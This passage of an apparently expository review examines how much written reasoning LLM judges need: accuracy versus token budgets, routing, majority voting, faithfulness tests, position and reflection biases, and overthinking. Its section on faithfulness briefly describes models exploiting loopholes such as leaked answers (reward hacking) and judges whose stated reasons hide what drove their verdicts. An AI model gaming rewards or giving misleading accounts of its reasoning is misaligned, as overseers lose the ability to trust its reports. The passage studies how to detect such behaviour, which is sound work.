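These judges write their reasoning first and then a short final response that contains the verdict. If a program stops the reasoning at 500 tokens but doesn't limit the final response, the judge can continue its analysis there, and the "500-token" result may really come from 1,500 tokens. The researchers therefore allowed only 100 tokens after the reasoning ended, a limit they chose because the 32B judge had never needed more to state its verdict.

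But that measurement came from the judge's ordinary responses. A judge whose reasoning has just been cut off may use up its 100 tokens continuing the analysis and never reach a verdict. If this happened in 10% of cases and the program counted them as wrong, accuracy would be 5 points lower than if the judge had guessed in those cases. The loss would be greatest at the lowest limits, making the curve look steeper. Anyone repeating the test should record the share of responses with no verdict at each limit.

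The 32B version of DirectJudge scored 90.4% with no reasoning. If a judge that normally reasons scores below that when its reasoning limit is low, then part of the rise at higher limits only recovers accuracy it lost by being cut off. The result is still useful for deciding whether to cut off an existing long-reasoning judge, but deciding how long a new judge should reason requires training at several lengths.

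### Where reasoning adds little or does harm

Zhang and colleagues tested which subjects benefit from reasoning. They ran Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters in thinking and non-thinking modes on JudgeBench, RewardBench and RewardBench 2. On all three benchmarks, mathematics and coding showed the largest gains relative to cost. Safety and knowledge questions gained little, and on some of them reasoning lowered accuracy.

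With reasoning, their overall figures rose from 70.0% to 78.4% for the smallest model, from 82.0% to 86.5% for the middle one, and from 82.2% to 87.9% for the largest. The prompt for the non-reasoning mode still asked for a short explanation, so the comparison is between a short trace and a long one. That may partly explain why the 4B model gained less here than in the Qwen3 experiment above, although the test data also differed.

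They also read individual cases and found three patterns. An example of each makes the differences easier to see.

**Reasoning helps when the judge has to check something.** In a JudgeBench problem, the right answer depended on how many times 7 divides the product of the numbers from 1 to 50. The non-reasoning judge chose answer B for its detailed explanation, even though B had miscounted the contribution of 49. The reasoning judge worked out the count itself (7 multiples of 7, plus 1 extra factor of 7 from 49, makes 8) and chose A.

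**Reasoning is unnecessary when the difference between two answers is obvious.** One answer said that Mars looks red because of iron oxide, and the other said copper oxide. The judge chose the iron oxide answer in both modes.

**Reasoning can make the judge choose the wrong response.** On a multiple-choice medical question about testing a patient's sense of vibration, the non-reasoning judge chose response B, which was correct. The reasoning judge decided that a different answer option was right, marked response B down for disagreeing with it, and chose response A.

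Zhang and colleagues describe this last pattern as reasoning that brings in irrelevant considerations. In the medical example, though, the judge seems to have made a factual error and then applied it consistently. The non-reasoning judge was right, but partly for a poor reason: it praised B for being more detailed. The reasoning judge's error fits the weak results on knowledge questions. A judge can work out how many times 7 divides a number, but if it doesn't know a medical fact, 1,000 more tokens won't supply it and may only make the judge more committed to its mistake.

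Safety is different again, because the judge mainly needs to know the policy. In the Qwen3 experiment, giving the 4B model written safety criteria raised its accuracy from 84.2% to 95.3% with reasoning off, and used about a quarter more compute. Turning reasoning on without the criteria raised accuracy to only 87.7% and used more compute than adding the criteria. The 1.7B model showed the same pattern, reaching 84.5% with the criteria and 71.7% with reasoning. On the Netflix guidelines, reasoning lowered several models' scores. In these cases it makes sense to improve the instructions before lengthening the reasoning.

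*Multi-Crit* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2025) tested judges on answers to questions about images, with separate human verdicts for criteria such as factual accuracy, logic and clarity. On open-ended tasks, GPT-4o, which has no extended reasoning phase, agreed with the human verdicts on individual criteria 69.6% of the time, and the reasoning models o4-mini, o3 and GPT-5 scored between 68.5% and 69.7%. On tasks in mathematics, science and puzzles, GPT-4o scored 69.8%, while the other three reached 77% to 81%. The models differ in other ways, so the gap can't all be attributed to reasoning, but the controlled tests showed the same split between subjects.

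Learning to solve problems can make a model a worse judge in one respect. Xiong and colleagues tested three models trained with GRPO on reasoning tasks such as mathematics and charts. After training, all three were better at solving problems but worse, as judges, at noticing when each of two answers was better on a different criterion. The training rewarded only a correct final answer, which may have taught the models to look for a single overall winner.

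### Deciding case by case

If reasoning helps with some comparisons and wastes tokens on others, using it selectively could save money. The simplest method is to ask the judge whether it needs to reason. When Zhang and colleagues tried this with three Qwen3 models, each answered yes more than 99% of the time.

They built a separate router called RACER instead. It learns from comparisons that the judge has already made both with and without reasoning, with a record of which verdicts were right and how many tokens each used. A small network takes numerical representations of the question and the two answers and outputs a probability of turning reasoning on. Training rewards correct verdicts and penalizes token use, and the penalty increases while average token use is over budget.

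A router trained on one kind of question may do badly on another, so RACER gives extra weight to the training cases where the router does worst. Each case gets a weight proportional to exp((average r − r)/τ), where r is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one. On the standard tests τ was 1, so a wrong verdict counted about 2.7 times as much as a correct one.

In a pair of eight-billion-parameter Llama models, the ordinary model scored 67.3%, while the version trained to reason scored 79.9% and used 4.1 times as many tokens. With a budget of 2.5, the router scored 80.4% at 2.45 times the tokens, while choosing at random scored 75.0% at 2.9 times. The router's half-point lead over constant reasoning is too small to mean much, but it used about 40% fewer tokens with no loss of accuracy, which shows that the long trace was unnecessary for many of these comparisons.

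Zhang and colleagues expect larger judges to have less room for improvement because they already do well without reasoning. But the gains they measured fall from 8.3 points to 4.5 and then rise to 5.7 as model size increases, and the Qwen3 experiment found a gain of about 10 points at every size. All of these controlled comparisons use open models with at most 32 billion parameters, so they are a poor basis for predicting how much the far stronger models of late 2026 would gain. A developer who uses one of those stronger models as a judge should run the test on it directly.

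### Different reasoning at about the same length

None of the tests so far separates the number of tokens from what the judge does with them. *Beyond Length Scaling* comes closest. It trained four versions of an eight-billion-parameter judge from the same base model, changing the structure of the reasoning they learned to imitate:

- **Ordinary:** an unstructured comparison of the two answers.
- **Breadth:** a longer list of criteria. A language model wrote two separate evaluations of each pair, then merged them and removed duplicates.
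- **Depth:** a solution to the user's problem first, followed by a judgment on a few criteria in light of that solution.
- **Mixed:** breadth for pairs where the label reflects preference, and depth for pairs where one answer is objectively correct. This version is called Mix-GRM.

Each judge first learned by imitation from about 9,000 examples and then went through GRPO on another 21,000, with a reward based only on the verdict. The table gives average accuracy on preference tasks and correctness tasks from five test sets, along with the number of tokens the final judges wrote:

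| Judge | Preference, after imitation | Correctness, after imitation | Preference, after GRPO | Correctness, after GRPO | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 68.2 | 72.2 | 68.9 | 76.4 | Not reported |
| Breadth | 69.3 | 70.2 | 71.0 | 71.5 | 824 |
| Depth | 65.9 | 72.8 | 71.0 | 77.7 | 702 |
| Mixed | 70.0 | 73.5 | 72.6 | 78.7 | 731 |

After imitation, each structure raised accuracy on one kind of task and lowered it on the other. Covering more criteria raised accuracy by 1.1 points on preference tasks and lowered it by 2.0 points on correctness tasks. Solving the problem first raised accuracy by 0.6 points on correctness tasks and lowered it by 2.3 points on preference tasks.

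Two examples show how this happens. In one, a user asked in Japanese whether Afghanistan is a puppet of Pakistan. One answer was detailed but in English, and the other was in Japanese. The breadth judge included the reply's language among its criteria and chose the Japanese answer. The depth judge worked through the history, found the English answer more thorough and overlooked the language mismatch. In the other, a chemistry question asked which of several reactions was most likely. The breadth judge favored the wrong answer because it discussed every option. The depth judge worked out that zinc would displace silver and chose the answer with that reaction.

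The depth judge solves the problem first, while the breadth judge lists more criteria. After GRPO, the depth judge caught up with the breadth judge on preference tasks (71.0% each) and was still 6.2 points ahead on correctness. The summary in *Beyond Length Scaling*, that each structure suits one kind of task, therefore fits the judges after imitation better than those after GRPO.

The last two columns matter most for the question of length. The breadth judge wrote 17% more than the depth judge and was clearly less accurate on correctness tasks, so the extra tokens didn't make up for leaving out the check. The two Netflix judges wrote traces of almost equal length but had very different scores, which also suggests that accuracy depends on more than length. Because the ordinary judge's length is missing, we can't tell how much of Mix-GRM's lead over it comes from better structure and how much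 from writing more.

Accuracy rose as the researchers merged more evaluations, from one up to four. But keeping only the ten most common criteria from the four worked better than keeping all of them, because the rarer criteria lengthened the reasoning and made the judge less accurate.

Mix-GRM learned to adapt its reasoning style to the task, unlike the models that requested reasoning every time. Its style matched the task type 73% of the time after imitation training and 95% after GRPO, although the reward did not explicitly score style. A judge may be able to learn from results what kind of reasoning a case needs, even if it cannot identify this in advance.

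### One long trace or several short ones

A developer with tokens to spend can also run the judge several times and take the majority verdict. *Reward Reasoning Model* reports how much this adds. The PPE rows cover knowledge, mathematics and science questions with checkable answers:

| Judge | Test | One trace | Majority vote | Traces per vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | RewardBench | 82.2 | 84.8 | 16 |
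| 32B | RewardBench | 91.2 | 91.9 | 16 |
| 7B | PPE | 70.3 | 72.4 | 5 |
| 32B | PPE | 80.7 | 81.7 | 5 |

Voting improved accuracy every time, but the gains were small for the compute it used. Sampling sixteen traces from the 7B judge takes about three and a half times as much compute as sampling one from the 32B judge, if the traces are similar in length, and the 32B judge is still 6.4 points more accurate.

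The gains are small because the judge keeps making the same mistakes. If each trace from the 7B judge had an independent 70.3% chance of being right on every PPE pair, a majority of five would be right 84% of the time, but it was right only 72.4% of the time. On most of the pairs it got wrong, the judge must have been wrong in most of its attempts. Voting can only correct errors that vary between runs, so it doesn't help when the judge picks the more detailed answer every time because it never does the arithmetic.

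A longer trace can fix that kind of mistake, provided the judge uses the extra length to check its work. The Qwen3 experiment comes closest to a direct comparison. With reasoning off, combining several verdicts from the 4B model raised its average accuracy by 0.9 points at three times the compute. A single trace with reasoning on raised it by 10.5 points at 1.8 times the compute. This is strong evidence that reasoning helps more than repeated quick verdicts, at least for an untrained judge on a test where mathematics and code make up a quarter of the average.

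Voting works better in other settings. Xiong and colleagues measured how often judges got every criterion right for a pair of answers, which even the best models do poorly. Majority voting raised o4-mini's score from 32.8% to 37.1% on open-ended tasks and from 53.2% to 57.9% on reasoning tasks. GPT-4o improved by similar amounts, but most other models showed no consistent gain. In the Netflix study, voting raised the score when the judge gave quick verdicts but lowered it when the judge reasoned first. When a judge's reasoning tends to err in the same direction, majority voting makes it give the wrong verdict more consistently.

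None of these studies compares one long reasoning trace with several short ones that use the same total number of tokens. A developer could run this comparison with a limit of 2,000 tokens per pair, used for either one trace of up to 2,000 tokens or five of up to 400. The short traces should come from a judge trained to finish in 400 tokens, since otherwise the test would mostly measure the effect of interruption. The results should be reported separately for mathematics, safety, knowledge and preference, because an average could hide a gain in one and a loss in another. With five traces, the developer could also see from a 3–2 split that the verdict could easily have gone the other way, which a single trace can't show.

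## Checking whether the reasoning decides the verdict or only looks thorough

A judge can pick a winner while reading two answers and then write 900 tokens in support of that choice. The coherent filler from the Netflix judge shows that a trace can look like reasoning while contributing almost nothing. Accuracy with and without reasoning is an average over many pairs, so it can't show what a single trace did. To find that out, an auditor has to change the trace and check whether the verdict changes.

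### Four tests on one comparison

Suppose a user asks what an $80 coat costs after 25% off and then a further 10% off the reduced price. Answer A, neatly laid out under headings, adds the discounts to get 35% and gives $52. Answer B is one line long and gives the right price, $54. The judge picks B after writing this invented trace:

> (1) The question involves two discounts in a row. (2) Answer A adds them and gets $52. (3) Answer B gets $54. (4) Taking 25% off $80 leaves $60. (5) Taking 10% off $60 leaves $54. (6) So Answer B is right.

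One test is to stop the trace at several points, add the words that normally introduce the verdict, and read the probability of each letter. Here are two possible results, also invented:

| Trace stops after | Probability of B if the verdict was settled early | Probability of B if the calculation decided it |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing written | 0.96 | 0.30 |
| Sentence 3 | 0.96 | 0.35 |
| Sentence 4 | 0.97 | 0.60 |
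| Sentence 5 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

In the middle column, the judge favored B before it wrote anything, so the calculation made no real difference. The verdict may still be sound, because a capable model can work out $54 while reading the prompt. In the last column, the judge favored the neater answer until it did the sum. If the probability of B started high and then fell, that would be a sign of overthinking.

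Another test replaces the trace with neutral text of the same length, such as "I am reading the two answers" repeated. If the judge picks B as often as before, it didn't need the trace's content. If it does better than with no trace but worse than with its own, the extra tokens alone helped a little, perhaps by giving the model more computation before the verdict. A large drop is harder to interpret, because the judge probably wasn't trained on pages of such text, and the unfamiliar input may itself make the verdicts worse.

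One way to test whether the verdict follows the reasoning is to change sentence 4 to "Taking 35% off $80 leaves $52", delete everything after it and let the judge continue. If the verdict switches to A, the text can change the verdict. The best result is a continuation that corrects the error, explaining that the discounts apply one after the other, and keeps verdict B, because the judge is then both using its reasoning and correcting it. If the verdict stays B with no mention of the error, it probably did not come from the trace.

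*Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) describes a way to add errors to mathematical reasoning, in which a second model writes one plausible but wrong step in the style of the earlier ones. It also uses a model to paraphrase traces without changing their content, which is a useful control. If a paraphrase also changes the verdict, the judge is reacting to the wording.

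The last test gives the judge a trace from another case with the final sentence removed, such as one supporting Answer A on the capital of Australia. If the judge picks A in the coat case, it is following the trace without checking that it concerns the right question. If it picks B, it has either detected the mismatch or ignored the trace, and letting it write another sentence may show which.

The judge might favor B at 0.96 before writing anything and still switch to A after an inserted error. These results are compatible because text that can change a verdict didn't necessarily decide the original one. Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, draw a similar distinction for a judge's internal activations. On a benchmark where the worse answer looks better, the verdicts of 50 judges matched human labels only 45.6% of the time. A small classifier using the same judges' activations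 reached 84.6%, or 68.6% after the researchers removed the influence of length and other surface features. The activations therefore contained useful information that the verdicts didn't reflect. The researchers could also change verdicts by editing activations, but they don't conclude that the judges had used the information the classifier found.

### Judges forced to answer early

The simplest test removes the whole reasoning trace. *The First Token Is Not the Verdict* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) compares the verdict a judge gives when forced to answer at once with the verdict it reaches after writing. If not forced, three Qwen3 judges would have started with something other than a verdict on 12% to 49% of pairs. On such pairs, the forced verdict usually went to whichever answer came first. Pooled over 924 of these pairs, swapping the order of the two answers changed the forced verdict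 in 89.7% of cases and the verdict reached after writing in 47.5%.

Writing made these verdicts much less dependent on order but had little effect on accuracy, which differed by less than one point between the two methods in seven of ten conditions. A confident early verdict in the truncation test may therefore reflect only position bias. In the coat example, an auditor should force the verdict with the answers in both orders and treat it as settled only if the judge picks $54 both times.

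Villuri and colleagues also counted how often a judge began by choosing one response and then switched to the other after reasoning. This happened on at most 5.5% of pairs. The reasoning rarely changed the initial verdict, but this could be because most first choices were right and the reasoning confirmed them.

A judge's confidence at the end of a trace doesn't show when it decided. In *Cherry-pick Override* (2026), a judge filled in a reasoning field and then a verdict field. Across 279 responses, the probability of the verdict it wrote never fell below 0.99998, because the reasoning had already determined the verdict. An auditor has to cut the trace off before the sentence that names the winner, which is sentence 6 in the coat trace.

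*EDIT* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cuts off the reasoning of an eight-billion-parameter exam-marking model after each step and calculates the expected mark from the probability of every possible mark. In the paper's illustration, the model correctly credits two points on a four-mark question, then rejects two correct phrases because their wording differs from the mark scheme. The expected mark moves away from the true one at that step. Revising only that step restores the right mark, so the reasoning affected the outcome in this case. However, the researchers worked on traces that had gone wrong and kept a revision if any of several continuations reached the right mark, so their method can show that a step matters in some cases but not how often.

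They also hid the student's answer and measured how much harder each step became to predict. Generic remarks stay easy to predict, so this measure might detect coherent filler. But it could also flag useful steps. "Taking 25% off $80 leaves $60" is the most useful kind of sentence in the coat trace, and it is just as easy to predict with both answers hidden.

Wu and colleagues trained the grader with a penalty for steps at which the expected mark was too far from the true one. On a set of Chinese exam answers, agreement with the reference marks rose from 0.727 for the untrained model to 0.794, where 1 is perfect. A model trained with ordinary GRPO scored 0.689. Developers who copy this method should check whether the grader commits to a mark too early, because one that writes the right mark in its first step can avoid the penalty whatever it writes afterwards.

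None of these studies gave a judge equally long filler or a trace from another case. Most of the remaining evidence comes from models that solve problems or play games. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) summarizes earlier work as showing that reasoning models settle on a decision early in the trace and that the rest of the trace has little effect on the answer.

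*Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) detects models that exploit a loophole, such as an answer leaked in a problem's ID number, by checking how early they settle on an answer. The method cuts the reasoning trace at several lengths, forces an answer at each point and estimates the reward. A model that cheats earns its reward after very little reasoning. In mathematics, the method detected cheating over 65% better than a 72-billion-parameter model that read the traces. The results would be harder to interpret for judges, because an honest judge also settles easy pairs early and a guess between two answers is right half the time.

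*RFEval* (2026) inserted false reasoning into the traces of problem-solving models. In most of them, the later reasoning and the answer both changed. Some Qwen and DeepSeek-R1 models instead silently corrected the error, reaching an answer that didn't follow from the text before it. The paper also found that reinforcement learning can weaken the link between reasoning and answer, which is a concern for judges trained on verdicts alone.

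### Reasons written after the choice

Many judge prompts ask for the verdict first and an explanation second. A language model writes from left to right, so the explanation can't have influenced the verdict. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) show how misleading these explanations can be. They gave six judges pairs of answers with invented labels, such as a date of 1950 for one and 2025 for the other, and then swapped the labels.

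On 100 pairs of factual explanations, swapping the dates changed how often GPT-4o picked the first answer by 30 percentage points. On 100 pairs of creative writing, the swap changed Claude 3 Haiku's rate by 71 points. The dates did not appear in either model's reasons. They appeared in 57% of Qwen3-235B's reasons on the factual pairs, but its rate still changed by 32 points.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) points out that a model may mention a hint in order to reject it, so a mention doesn't prove that the hint influenced the answer. Automatic checks for admitted reliance on a hint can also be inaccurate. In the paper's tests, only 36% of the traces gpt-oss-20b flagged as admitting such reliance were flagged correctly, compared with 80% for GPT-4o.

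Asking judges for evidence before the verdict may reduce their bias toward longer text. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) had five judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters compare two paraphrases of the same summary, one padded with redundant text. With a plain prompt, the padding moved 4% to 11% of outcomes toward the longer version. A prompt that listed criteria such as accuracy and completeness raised this to 9% to 14%. When the judge had to write notes with quotations and then score from those notes alone, the shift was at most 2%.

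The criteria prompt printed in the study still puts the verdict before the explanation, so the evaluator may not have written any reasoning before its verdict. The notes also led to far more ties than the plain prompt, which leaves fewer verdicts for padding to change. Tapwal and colleagues give no confidence intervals. Their result is a reason to try the notes but doesn't establish that they work.

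### Judges that respond to signs of thought

Text that only resembles deliberation can affect a judge's verdict even when the judge didn't write it. *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2025) compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and a smaller model distilled from it, with three models without extended reasoning. On one set of preference pairs, DeepSeek-R1 was right 85% of the time when the better answer came second and 60% when it came first.

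The researchers suspected that the models were treating the earlier answer as a draft and the later one as the conclusion. To test this, they inserted "wait, wait, wait... let me think about it" between the answers. This strengthened the DeepSeek models' preference for the later answer, an effect the researchers call *superficial reflection bias*. In the coat example, if $54 came first and $52 second, inserting the phrase between them would make the judge more likely to choose $52.

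Training to reason is unlikely to be the whole cause. DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't reason at length, had a stronger preference for the later answer on the same pairs (93% against 39%) and responded similarly to the phrase. The experiment also needs a control with a neutral sentence in place of the phrase, since any interruption might have an effect.

Wang and colleagues tried three remedies: a system prompt that warned about specific biases, five worked examples, and an instruction to reflect on possible bias. They tested these on other biases, not on the phrase. When a false statement claimed that most people favored the wrong answer, average accuracy on one preference set rose from 47% to 66% with the warning, 74% with the examples and 57% with reflection. The remedies had little effect on position bias, the bias most similar to the phrase effect. DeepSeek-R1's gap between the two positions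 on that set fell from 4 points to 1 with the warning but rose to 8 with the instruction to reflect.

JudgeBiasBench, from Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, measures the phrase's effect on 500 human-labeled pairs. The better answer always comes first, followed by the phrase and then the worse answer. The table gives the share of originally right verdicts that became wrong, next to the share that became wrong when the better answer moved to second place:

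| Judge | Wrong after the phrase | Wrong after the order changed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 7.1% | 45.8% |
| o4-mini | 8.5% | 9.1% |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 8.7% | 25.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 11.4% | 7.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.9% | 9.6% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 13.5% | 52.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 33.7% | 30.0% |

Four older models trained specifically as judges fell between 9.7% and 19.2%. Qwen3-8B looks the most resistant to the phrase, but it strongly prefers whichever answer comes first, and the better answer came first in this test. Zhou and colleagues conclude that reasoning models are less biased overall. The pattern is weak for this bias, since Kimi-K2-Instruct, which isn't a reasoning model, did better than DeepSeek-R1.

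Some of these changes are probably ordinary variation. Across all 12 biases in the benchmark, Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed 384 verdicts from right to wrong and 291 from wrong to right, a net loss of about two points. The study doesn't report the two kinds of change separately for the phrase alone. Its newest judges date from 2025, so the figures are a poor guide to the strongest models of late 2026.

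Zhou and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on pairs with these biases built in. Across all 12 biases, the share of right verdicts that became wrong fell from 26.9% to 10.8%. The same training without the biased pairs lowered it to 20.7%. The judge trained on biased pairs was more accurate on biased pairs (77.4%) than on the originals (72.1%). The misleading cue always favored the worse answer in training, so the judge may have learned to treat the cue as a sign of the wrong answer. Before relying on such a judge, a developer should test it with the cue placed before the better answer.

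Reasoning inside the answers can also mislead a judge. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) found that weak judges often overrate a wrong answer when it comes with fluent reasoning. Strong judges are more selective, but high-quality reasoning that leads to a wrong answer still misleads them.

### Requested length and actual length

If longer reasoning makes judgment more careful, bias should fall as reasoning grows. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, tested this on seven models from four families, with 30 short management scenarios and 12,350 calls. Each scenario had a neutral version and one with an irrelevant feature, such as a number that might pull an estimate toward it (*anchoring*). The bias score is the change in the average choice between the two versions, divided by the length of the scale. An 11-point scale has a length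 of 10, so a shift from 4 to 6 scores 0.2.

Kraishan set the reasoning models a ceiling on thinking tokens and recorded how many they actually used:

| Ceiling | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.1 | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,188 | 1,074 |
| 1,024 | 437 | 116 | 1,555 | 1,321 |
| 4,096 | 575 | 118 | 1,605 | 1,440 |
| 8,192 | 620 | 118 | 1,617 | 1,436 |

Raising GPT-5.1's limit on reasoning tokens eightfold added only two tokens, because the service relaying the requests converted every limit to the same effort setting. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 ignored the limit. Someone who plotted bias against the requested limit would have concluded that eight times as much reasoning doesn't help GPT-5.1, even though the model never did that much.

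No model's bias fell reliably as the number of tokens it actually used increased. Reasoning models scored slightly higher for bias than their non-reasoning counterparts, by 0.031, but this difference could easily be due to chance. Telling models to repeat every number in the prompt before answering lowered anchoring in all five scenarios that tested it, but only by 0.015 from an average of 0.163, and the result just missed statistical significance.

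The lesson about measurement applies directly to judges, so an auditor who sets a token budget should also record how many tokens the judge used, in case the setting doesn't work. The result on bias is much weaker evidence about judging, because Kraishan's models chose management options instead of comparing answers and each bias had only five scenarios. Also, Claude, the only model that used more tokens when the ceiling rose, averaged at most 620. Anchoring is probably the most relevant of the six biases, since a judge that sees an earlier score in its prompt might move its own score toward it.

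### The case for written reasoning

Judges do perform better with reasoning in several tests. The Qwen3 study by Jayarao and colleagues found that reasoning made verdicts more consistent when answers switched places or were padded. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports that most judges became less consistent when told to give a verdict with no explanation. On the paper's harder set, Qwen3-30B's consistency worsened by 52%, while DeepSeek-V3's held steady or improved.

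When Wang and colleagues added false claims about majority opinion to preference pairs, the reasoning models lost less accuracy than their non-reasoning counterparts in seven of eight comparisons. But DeepSeek-R1's accuracy still fell from 73% to 37% on one set. In the training experiment by Zhou and colleagues, judges that first learned to imitate written reasoning ended with bias rates of 10.8% to 14.1%, depending on which model had written the reasoning. A judge that first learned to give only verdicts ended with a rate of 14.3%.

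People can also check written reasoning. Anyone with a calculator can confirm sentences 4 and 5 of the coat trace, so the trace is useful as an argument even if it isn't a record of how the judge chose. It can also expose what *R-Align* (2026) calls spurious correctness, where a judge picks the right answer for unsound reasons. If the judge had chosen B because "shorter answers are usually right", its verdict would still have matched the label, and only the trace would have revealed the problem.

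This benefit depends on readers checking the text instead of being reassured by its length. Kraishan writes that longer visible deliberation invites trust, but the study had no human participants, and none of the other work on judges described here measured that trust. A direct test would show three groups of people the wrong verdict, A, for the coat. The first group would get two sentences of support, the second two paragraphs of fluent filler, and the third a full calculation with the mistake in plain view. If the second group accepted the verdict more often than the first, the filler would be making the error harder to catch. The third group would show whether a longer rationale can make errors easier to catch when it contains something to check.

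## Finding and enforcing the right length of reasoning

If the last part of a trace rarely changes the verdict, a judge could stop earlier and cost less to run. Deciding where to stop is difficult because the same judge may need 50 tokens for one comparison and 2,000 for another. Most research on this concerns *overthinking*, or reasoning past the point where it helps. Nearly all of these studies test models on mathematics, science or coding problems, so the results may not carry over to judges.

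### Wasted reasoning and lost answers

The literature on overthinking goes back to December 2024, when Chen, Xu and colleagues published *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?*. According to a summary in *DRPO* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025), reasoning models wrote about 1,000 tokens to add 2 and 3, while ordinary models needed about 10. The extra tokens are wasted, but the answer is still correct. Overthinking does harm when a model reaches the right answer, keeps reasoning, and ends with a wrong one.

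*How Much Thinking is Enough?* (Zhai, Yan and colleagues, 2026) measures waste by applying the truncation test described earlier to correct traces, forcing an answer after each step. If a trace has N steps but needs only the first k to reach the right answer, its redundancy is 1 − k/N. A 20-step trace that needs only the first four steps has a redundancy of 80%.

Four reasoning models produced 1,880 correct traces on 210 mathematics problems. Average redundancy was between 61% and 93% in all eight combinations of model and test set, and in six of them the median trace needed only its first step. Even on the hardest competition problems, average redundancy was between 46% and 85%. When GPT-4o mini read the same partial traces and gave the answer instead, redundancy fell to between 31% and 60%. A model can often finish a calculation without writing it down, so someone auditing a trace may need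 more of it than the model does.

Zhai and colleagues also prove that if the reward ignores length, no finite average stopping point is optimal, and they recommend adding a length penalty. Their proof doesn't predict what every training run will do, since Think-RM's traces got shorter under a reward that ignored length.

Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, measured harm with a similar method. Their rate is the share of questions on which the model reaches the right answer at some point but finishes with a wrong one. These are the results for Qwen3:

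| Test | No reasoning | Full trace | Stopped at the first right answer | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 37.0% | 55.8% | 77.9% | 22.1% |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 25.0% | 58.3% | 91.7% | 33.3% |

No real system could match the "first right answer" column, because it would have to know the answer to know when to stop. The column also counts answers that were right by chance, since GPQA is multiple-choice and a trace that switches between options for more than 100 steps will often land on the right one. Chance is probably not the whole explanation, though. Free-form answers are harder to guess, yet in tests with images the rate of harm was higher on free-form questions (0.24) than on multiple-choice ones (0.11).

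Lucky hits would be a much bigger problem for judges, because they choose between only two verdicts. A judge that switches even once must have held the right verdict at some point, so every wrong verdict after a switch would count as harm. An auditor who adapts the method should count a verdict as reached only if the judge holds it over several cuts in a row, with the answers presented in both orders.

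Caldarella and colleagues tried stopping a model once its answer had stayed the same for two steps. This reduced waste, cutting the average trace from 17.2 steps to 5.1, but accuracy fell from 66.5% to 63.2%, and the share of lost right answers rose from 10.1% to 14.1%. Some of those traces would probably have returned to the right answer if they had continued. Arithmetic slips were never the most common cause of a lost answer. In one example, a model correctly answered that krill would decline if gulls disappeared, then changed its answer to herring, even though herring increased in its own explanation.

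### The best length for one answer and for a vote

*On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (ICML 2026) varied reasoning length by training copies of the same models with different length penalties, rather than by cutting traces short.

Accuracy often rose with length up to a point, then leveled off or fell. On AIME 2024, the best copy of Qwen3-4B-Base scored 24.7% with about 6,600 tokens per answer, while the copy with no penalty scored 19.5% with more than 12,000. The pattern also appeared in code generation. It was weaker for Qwen3-1.7B, where the copy with no penalty matched or slightly beat the best of the others.

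The researchers also sampled many answers to each problem and checked whether the most common one was right. This measure kept improving with length, even where the accuracy of single answers had stopped rising or had started to fall. An invented example with a judge shows how both can be true. The judge gives ten verdicts on each of three pairs:

| | Right verdicts, shorter traces | Right verdicts, longer traces |
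|---|---|---|
| Pair 1 | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Pair 2 | 9 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Pair 3 | 4 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| All verdicts | 23 of 30 (77%) | 20 of 30 (67%) |
| Pairs with a right majority | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

Longer reasoning made the judge's majority verdict on pair 3 correct, but it also made the judge less consistent on the other two pairs. The share of verdicts that disagree with the majority, which the study calls *mode leakage*, rose from 17% to 33%.

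A developer who takes one verdict per pair should therefore look for the reasoning length at which single verdicts are most accurate. Longer traces might improve accuracy under a majority vote, although every vote repeats the extra computation. The gain may be small for judges, as the voting results in *Reward Reasoning Model* showed.

### Training with a charge for length, and with a payment for it

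*To Think or Not to Think* tested both directions on Qwen3 models that solve mathematics problems. Let c be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, L the length of the reasoning, and L_max the limit. The two rewards were

c − L/L_max and c + L/L_max.

Before any training, the researchers compared longer and shorter answers to the same questions. Length mattered mainly on questions that the model got right between 25% and 75% of the time. On those questions, accuracy was highest near the average length of the right answers and fell for shorter or longer answers. The model was nearly always right on easier questions and nearly always wrong on harder ones, whatever the length.

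Training Qwen3-1.7B with the minus-length reward shortened its reasoning at every level of difficulty. Accuracy barely changed on the hardest questions and dropped slightly on the easiest. It improved on questions the model had got right 25% to 50% of the time, and on many of those it had got right 50% to 75% of the time. The paper reports a similar pattern for other combinations of model and reward. These results go against the common assumption that harder questions need more tokens.

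Part of the pattern could be regression to the mean. If the same sample of answers is used both to group the questions and to calculate their "before" scores, scores that were low by chance will tend to rise on a second test, and scores that were high by chance will tend to fall. Testing the untrained model again with fresh samples would remove this effect.

Neither reward worked as intended over a long run. With the minus-length reward, Qwen3-4B's reasoning got shorter at first and then longer again, mainly because its wrong answers got longer. The researchers suspect that the pressure to be brief damaged the model's ability to finish a solution, which led to incoherent text. The plus-length reward lengthened the reasoning, but later increases came with the cyclic repetition described earlier. With either reward, the best checkpoint will probably come from early in the run, so it helps to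 save checkpoints often.

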